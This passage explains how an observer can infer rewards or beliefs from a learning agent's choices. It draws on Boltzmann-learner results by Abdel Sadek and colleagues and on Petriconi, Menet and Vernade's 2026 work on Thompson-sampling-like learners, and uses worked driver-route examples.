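A Boltzmann learner follows the Boltzmann-rational model but uses its current estimates of the actions' values, which converge to the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer of this learner who knows β can also recover the size of the differences. The observer counts how often the learner took each action, then works out the reward as if a single Boltzmann-rational policy had produced the whole record.

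Suppose β = 1, route A is better than route B by 1, and a new driver thinks for the first 100 trips that the routes are equally good. The driver takes A half the time during those trips and 73 per cent of the time afterwards. The observer estimates that A is better by 0.89 after 1,000 trips and by 0.99 after 10,000. The early mistakes stay in the data, but their effect on the estimate shrinks as the number of trips grows.

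The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weak for actions the learner rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open question whether the observer can match this learner's best action and overall policy at particular rates. For a single repeated choice, the observer can still identify the best action in the long run, because if every estimate is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best.

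The no-regret learner must eventually earn, on average, as much as someone who always chose well. The Boltzmann learner must eventually become the Boltzmann-rational expert assumed in 2007, with correct values for every action. The habitual driver, who never stops favouring the worse route, meets neither condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people may never estimate the values perfectly, and leave such learners to future work.

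Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, infer what the learner currently believes about the options, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their learners choose each option with roughly the probability they give it of being the best, similar to Thompson sampling, a common algorithm. The choices therefore depend on how uncertain the learner is as well as on the believed payoffs. The observer works out the uncertainty from how many times the learner has tried each option, which requires knowing how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much the payoffs vary.

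For example, suppose a driver takes route A 80 per cent of the time, and the driver's belief about each route has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under one version of the model, the driver believes that A is better by 0.84. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same choices would imply that the driver believes A is better by only 0.17.

The inference becomes less reliable as the learner explores less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a 99.9 per cent chance of taking A implies a difference of 3.1, and a 99.99 per cent chance implies 3.7. An observer would need tens of thousands of trips under unchanged beliefs to tell these apart. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the steps at which the learner is still trying alternatives, which become rarer as learning continues. If a driver is still exploring but wrongly believes that B is faster, the observer would accurately estimate that mistaken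 belief.
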